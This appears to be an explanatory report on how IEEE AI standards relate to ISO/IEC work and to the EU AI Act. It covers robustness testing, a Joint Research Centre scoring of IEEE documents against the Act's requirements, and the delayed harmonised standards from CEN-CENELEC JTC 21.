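Robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly when conditions change or someone tries to mislead it. The robustness standards fit together better because they cover different ways of checking it.

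ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021) gives background on existing methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. In April 2023, SC 42 agreed to ballot a third part on statistical methods.

A formal method starts with a precise property. Let *f*(*x*) be the network's classification of an image *x*, and let ε be the largest change under consideration. The network is robust at *x* if:

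*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ such that ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε

For the care-home camera, *x* could be an image of a person on the floor, and ε a 2% change in the brightness of any pixel. A proof would show that no combination of changes within that limit can make the network miss the fall. It would not cover larger changes, such as a chair blocking the view. Proofs also become difficult and require a lot of computation for large networks.

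IEEE 3129-2023 covers testing of image recognition services, and IEEE 3168-2024 covers testing of services that process language. Testers alter the inputs, either with ordinary faults such as blur and spelling mistakes or with changes an attacker has designed to cause errors. They then measure how much worse the service performs. They may not need access to the underlying network, which is useful when a customer buys AI as an online service.

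If testers try 1,000 altered images and the camera gets 30 wrong, its accuracy on them is 97%. If it gets none wrong, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. This figure comes from a common statistical rule: when a system makes no errors in *n* random, independent tests, the upper limit on its error rate is about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The rule does not apply to attacks, because an attacker will search for the rare images that fail instead of picking images at random.

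A company could use IEEE 3129 to test the whole service and ISO/IEC 24029-2 to prove a narrower property of the network inside it. A proof that the network withstands slight changes in brightness would be consistent with the service failing a test with heavy blur. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 came out before both IEEE standards, so it could not cite them. A future edition could usefully refer readers to IEEE's tests for images and language.

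### The International AI Standards Exchange

In July 2025, IEEE standards became part of the International AI Standards Exchange, a central collection of standards from IEEE and other organisations, meant to make AI standards easier to find. The idea grew out of *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a United Nations advisory body. IEEE (2025) announced that it was a partner in setting up the Exchange and that the collection included its portfolio of over 100 AI-related standards.

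The Exchange could help an engineer who knows only ISO/IEC 24029 discover that IEEE has a test method for language services. But a listing does not mean that ISO or IEC has reviewed an IEEE standard, or that the organisations have removed the overlap between their documents. Someone looking for guidance on AI governance could find both IEEE 2863 and ISO/IEC 38507 and still have to work out how they differ.

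A liaison goes further because it gives IEEE a chance to influence SC 42's drafts, but it does not show that SC 42 has used anything IEEE contributed. Joint publication is much stronger evidence, since both organisations have to approve the same text. Over 100 IEEE standards are in the Exchange, but IEEE 7000 is still the clearest example of joint publication on AI ethics, and a committee other than SC 42 handled it.

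### Should there be parallel standards?

Alpesh Shah, IEEE SA's managing director, defends having more than one route. In IEEE's announcement about the Exchange, he said that IEEE SA offers "multiple pathways to achieve consensus" and follows World Trade Organization principles, and argued that its work can serve national, regional or international needs. Shah has an obvious interest in this view, but part of it has independent support. Soler Garrido and colleagues, who work for the European Commission, found that many of the IEEE documents they examined were further along than their ISO/IEC equivalents or highly complementary to them.

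However, the same researchers also argued that reusing existing international standards avoids duplicated effort and saves time. They wanted European standards bodies to combine ISO/IEC and IEEE material on risk management to prevent fragmentation. Fragmentation would hurt small companies most, because they may have to buy and compare two standards to answer one question.

Parallel work is easiest to justify on robustness, where C/AISC has written tests for particular services and SC 42 has concentrated on general methods. It is harder to justify on governance, because IEEE 2863 came four years after ISO/IEC 38507 and mainly adds case studies. It is hardest to justify on terminology, because a second vocabulary is useful only if it fills gaps in the first. C/AISC could avoid most of the risk of duplication by citing ISO/IEC 22989 in P3123 before the draft goes to ballot.

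## IEEE standards and the European AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its heaviest duties fall on providers of high-risk AI, meaning systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as a model that shortlists job applicants. These providers must manage risks, govern data, keep logs and make human oversight possible, but the Act leaves most of the technical detail to standards. Researchers at the European Commission thought IEEE's ethics standards could supply some of that detail. So far, the draft European standards seem to have drawn far more on ISO and IEC work than on IEEE's.

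### Presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the Commission to CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, their counterpart for telecommunications. Once that body has written and approved the standard, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the cited standard then has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which must show that the system does not comply.

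Suppose the provider of the hiring model follows a harmonised standard on data quality. A regulator who thinks the training data leave out too many older applicants would have to show that the provider has broken the law. A provider that used IEEE 7003 instead could still comply, because harmonised standards are voluntary, but it would have to show that its methods meet the Act's requirements.

The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that a standard covers. An annex to each cited standard maps its clauses to the law. In CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft quality management standard, the annex matches one clause to the duty to report serious incidents and marks another paragraph of the Act as "not covered". It also makes the presumption for risk management conditional on the provider having a risk management system that complies with Article 9 of the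 Act. The provider would have to establish that compliance by means other than this standard.

The Commission's May 2023 request covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The European bodies can write a new standard for each area, or adopt or adapt an international one.

### How outside standards reach Europe

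ISO and IEC texts have an established route into European standards. The Vienna agreement links CEN with ISO, and the Frankfurt agreement links CENELEC with IEC. Under these agreements, a European standard can refer to an international standard or adopt it in full. The Frankfurt agreement also provides for joint planning and parallel voting, so that one draft can become both an international and a European standard.

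CEN and CENELEC have used this route for two documents on bias. AI Standards Hub's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* records the European edition of an ISO/IEC technical report, and CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC TS 12791:2024* (2024) is the European edition of a technical specification. Neither document gives a presumption of conformity. The first is only a report, and CEN approved the second provisionally, for an initial three years.

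IEEE seems to have no equivalent agreement. In slides from early 2024, CEN-CENELEC planned to "adopt or adapt" ISO/IEC texts but only to "adapt" those of other organisations, such as IEEE, and only "where available and legal". The last condition probably refers to copyright, since JTC 21 would need permission to reuse IEEE's wording. CEN could also use IEEE 7000 indirectly, by adopting its ISO/IEC edition in the same way as any other ISO text.

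IEEE's formal status with JTC 21 is unclear. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith counted 17 organisations with partner or liaison status, which lets them comment on drafts. He named four, including trade unions and equality bodies, but not IEEE, which could be among the other 13. JTC 21's scope, as Portail Qualité reproduces it, allows the committee to consider standards from "other relevant organisations".

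Soler Garrido and colleagues reported in January 2023 that IEEE, CEN, CENELEC and others had also launched joint workshop agreements on subjects such as digital sovereignty. A workshop agreement is quicker to produce and less formal than a European standard because the workshop's participants approve it themselves. It cannot give a presumption of conformity.

### The Joint Research Centre's review

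Soler Garrido and colleagues wrote their report to help European standards bodies plan their work for the Act. They reviewed eight IEEE documents that IEEE had supplied, most of them unfinished or unpublished. Three were sets of certification criteria from December 2019, written for ECPAIS, the forerunner of CertifAIEd.

Two experts assessed each document independently with the same questionnaire, then met to agree on a result. They scored the document from 0 to 1 against each legal requirement, roughly by multiplying the breadth of its coverage by the depth. A standard that covered three quarters of an article in three quarters of the ideal detail would get about 0.56. Other experts then compared the most relevant documents with ISO/IEC's work.

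| IEEE document | Risk management | Data governance | Record keeping | Transparency | Human oversight | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Quality management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7000, ethical design | 0.56 | 0.25 | – | 0.33 | – | – | – |
| P7001, transparency | – | – | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.38 | – | – |
| P7003, algorithmic bias | 0.56 | 0.60 | – | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.12 | – |
| 7010, well-being | 0.38 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.12 |
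| P2841, deep learning | 0.20 | – | – | – | – | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| ECPAIS, accountability | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| ECPAIS, transparency | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| ECPAIS, bias | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | – | 0.38 |

A dash means the researchers gave no score, generally because the document had little on that requirement. They called the scores "indicative" and advised readers not to rely on them alone. One problem with the scores is that bias matters to almost every requirement but has no article of its own in the Act, so a good standard on bias can receive several modest scores.

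The table is also out of date. The researchers compared the documents with the Commission's proposal, which the EU amended before adopting it in 2024. IEEE has since finished 7001 and 7003, and the version of 7003 they read was a first draft from almost three years before its approval.

### Transparency and record keeping

IEEE 7001 sets increasingly demanding levels of transparency for different groups of people, such as ordinary users, experts in the field and the technicians who investigate faults. For the care-home cameras, the company might meet the first two levels by giving night staff a description of how the cameras work, sample scenarios, and an interactive course in which they practise responding to alerts. At higher levels, the system would have to explain its decisions, for instance why it raised no alert for a resident who had fallen behind a chair. The most demanding levels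 can require explanations in ordinary language.

The researchers found that the lower levels matched the Act well. The higher levels went beyond what it requires, and some might have been impossible to achieve reliably with the methods then available. IEEE 7001 does not specify how to produce an explanation, and assessors could disagree about terms such as "detailed" and "appropriate". It scored only 0.38 for human oversight because it helps people understand a system but gives much less guidance on how they can intervene or take control.

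The draft's score of 0.75 for record keeping was the highest in the review. It covered inputs, outputs and decisions, with timestamps and standard formats, so that an investigator could reconstruct an incident. The researchers found few other standards on AI-specific logging, including logging of a system's intermediate states and internal events.

IEEE 7001 sets out what people should be able to understand, and ISO/IEC TS 6254, on explainability, describes techniques that might achieve it. But the draft of TS 6254 did not compare how mature those techniques were. Some give different explanations for the same decision on different runs, and an explanation may not reflect how the system reached its decision. The final text, published in 2025, may deal with these problems.

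### Bias

The researchers recommended the draft of IEEE 7003 as a priority source for the Act. It scored 0.60 for data governance, partly because of its practical advice on data from outside sources and on variables that can stand in for a protected characteristic. Its guidance on choosing metrics and on deciding when a bias is justified was weak and not fully developed.

ISO/IEC TR 24027 could fill the first of these gaps because it describes concrete metrics. It also classifies biases by source, whereas IEEE classifies them by mechanism. If the hiring model's training data left out everyone who applied on paper, the bias would count as a data problem under ISO/IEC's scheme and as an omission under IEEE's. ISO/IEC's scheme helps a developer find which stage to examine, while IEEE's works better as a checklist of what can go wrong.

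TR 24027 describes methods without requiring them. ISO/IEC TS 12791, on treating unwanted bias in machine learning, was meant to go further, but the version the researchers saw was little more than an outline. They therefore thought IEEE was well ahead, but CEN approved the European edition of TS 12791 on 12 October 2024, about two months before the IEEE SA Standards Board approved IEEE 7003.

### Risk management and well-being

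IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 23894 both deal with risk. ISO/IEC 23894 consists mostly of guidance to help an organisation manage the risks it faces from AI. A company that makes fall-detection cameras might use it to consider the cost of a lawsuit or a lost contract. IEEE 7000 starts with the product and the people it affects, such as residents who do not want staff to watch them. The Act also focuses on risks to people, so the researchers found IEEE 7000 especially useful, despite its score of only 0.56.

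They had two main reservations about IEEE 7000. It leaves the choice of values largely to its users, so a European version would have to put health, safety and fundamental rights first. That version would also have to go beyond early design, because the Act requires providers to keep managing risks after a product is on sale. ISO/IEC 23894 could not fill every gap, because it has too little on testing and on the risks that remain after a company has taken precautions.

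IEEE 7010, on well-being, covers the whole life of a system but works mainly with population-level indicators. A survey might find that residents feel safer in homes with cameras, even though one model of camera regularly misses falls. The researchers thought such surveys could supplement the monitoring of products already in use but could not replace a direct assessment of risk.

### Deep learning and the certification criteria

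P2841, on evaluating deep learning, was the only C/AISC document in the review. It gives developers a set of reliability indices and a process for choosing among them according to the severity of a hazard. It scored 0.50 for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, the highest score for that requirement. However, the researchers wanted more technical detail, including ways to test a model against deliberate attacks. P2841 also concentrates on classification and assesses a single model, whereas a product usually contains other software.

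ISO/IEC already had more detailed documents on much of what P2841 covers, including the 24029 series on robustness. The researchers therefore left P2841 out of their list of three particularly valuable IEEE standards, all of which came from the 7000 series. P2841 is only one document, so this is weak evidence about C/AISC as a whole. The committee's tests for image and language services, IEEE 3129 and 3168, came too late for the review and might have addressed some of the criticism.

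The ECPAIS criteria cover more of the Act than any of the standards, but usually in less depth. The accountability criteria scored 0.56 for human oversight, well above P7001's score, because they require evidence that staff understand a system's decisions and do not simply approve its output. But the researchers considered about half of these criteria repetitive, vague or irrelevant to the Act. The bias criteria had surprisingly little on training data. All three sets left much of the scoring to the individual assessor, a problem that CertifAIEd's later certification process might reduce.

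### What JTC 21 did

Soler Garrido and colleagues suggested bringing material from IEEE 7001 and 7003 into a general European standard on trustworthy AI that JTC 21 was then planning. A follow-up that May, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023), found that the international standards on JTC 21's list already covered part of the Act. JTC 21 planned to fill many of the remaining gaps with European standards.

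JTC 21 began with a more international outlook. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) presented the committee as a way to support SC 42, but by early 2024, according to CEN-CENELEC's slides, its plans included "homegrown" standards on trustworthiness, risk management and data.

One argument for new European standards, made in 2024 by the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, was that international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects individuals. The Commission has similarly explained that it requested a new quality management standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, which already existed, do not match the Act's.

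IEEE's ethics standards seem to fit that purpose better, but they are hard to find in the European texts. The October 2025 draft of the quality management standard has 21 bibliography entries, none from the 7000 series. The only IEEE text is ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the joint standard on system life cycles, which supplies the definition of "life cycle". More of the draft comes from ISO/IEC 42001, including one passage copied word for word.

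CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft known as prEN 18228, takes the same definition from an older edition of 15288, and six definitions about testing from another joint standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1. Its scope excludes "risk faced by organizations", so JTC 21 did choose the product-centred approach that the researchers had liked in IEEE 7000. But the draft cites product safety as its model and takes key definitions from standards for medical devices.

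JTC 21's programme for the Act covers some subjects with European editions of ISO/IEC standards, including ISO/IEC 24970 on logging and ISO/IEC 23282 on evaluating language systems. IEEE's highest score was on logging.

None of the major JTC 21 standards that Portail Qualité lists appears to be an adopted IEEE text either. Some address the same topics as IEEE's ethics work. EN 18274, published in 2026, sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists, a subject close to that of IEEE's P7999.1 and CertifAIEd's certification for professionals. JTC 21 is also writing guidelines on handling ethical issues during an AI system's life cycle, and IEEE 7000 does much the same for design.

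IEEE 7003 would be most useful for prEN 18283, JTC 21's draft on managing bias. According to DIN, Germany's national standards body, the draft covers bias in data and bias from an algorithm's design, both of which are central to IEEE 7003.

### Delays and the new deadlines

The European standards took longer than planned. The Joint Research Centre reported in 2024 that JTC 21 had struggled to agree on new projects and their scope. In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The working groups would still see each draft before a public enquiry, in which national members vote and comment. If the result was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the final vote and leave any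 comments for the next edition.

The boards called these measures exceptional and temporary. The aim was to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The measures also left less time to bring in outside material, so a useful proposal from IEEE might have to wait for a second edition.

By late 2026, progress was uneven:

| Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, harmonised from October |
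| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Sent to public enquiry in May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to public enquiry in May 2026, publication planned for May 2027 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft edition dated November 2026 |
| Transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | In development in July 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | In development in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development in July 2026 |

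Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists the quality management standard as harmonised from 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, the logging standard, gives a planned date five months after the boards' target.

The EU also gave providers more time. Under the original Act, the duties for most high-risk systems would have applied from August 2026, and those for AI built into certain regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the start to the availability of standards and other support, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The law that followed in July 2026 instead set fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the first group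 and 2 August 2028 for the second. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the "delayed preparation of standards" among the reasons.

The new schedule is still tight. The Commission took about three months after EN 18286 was adopted to make it a harmonised standard. If the logging standard comes out on time and the Commission takes as long with it, the provider of the hiring model will have a harmonised standard for logging by about the end of August 2027, three months before its duties begin.
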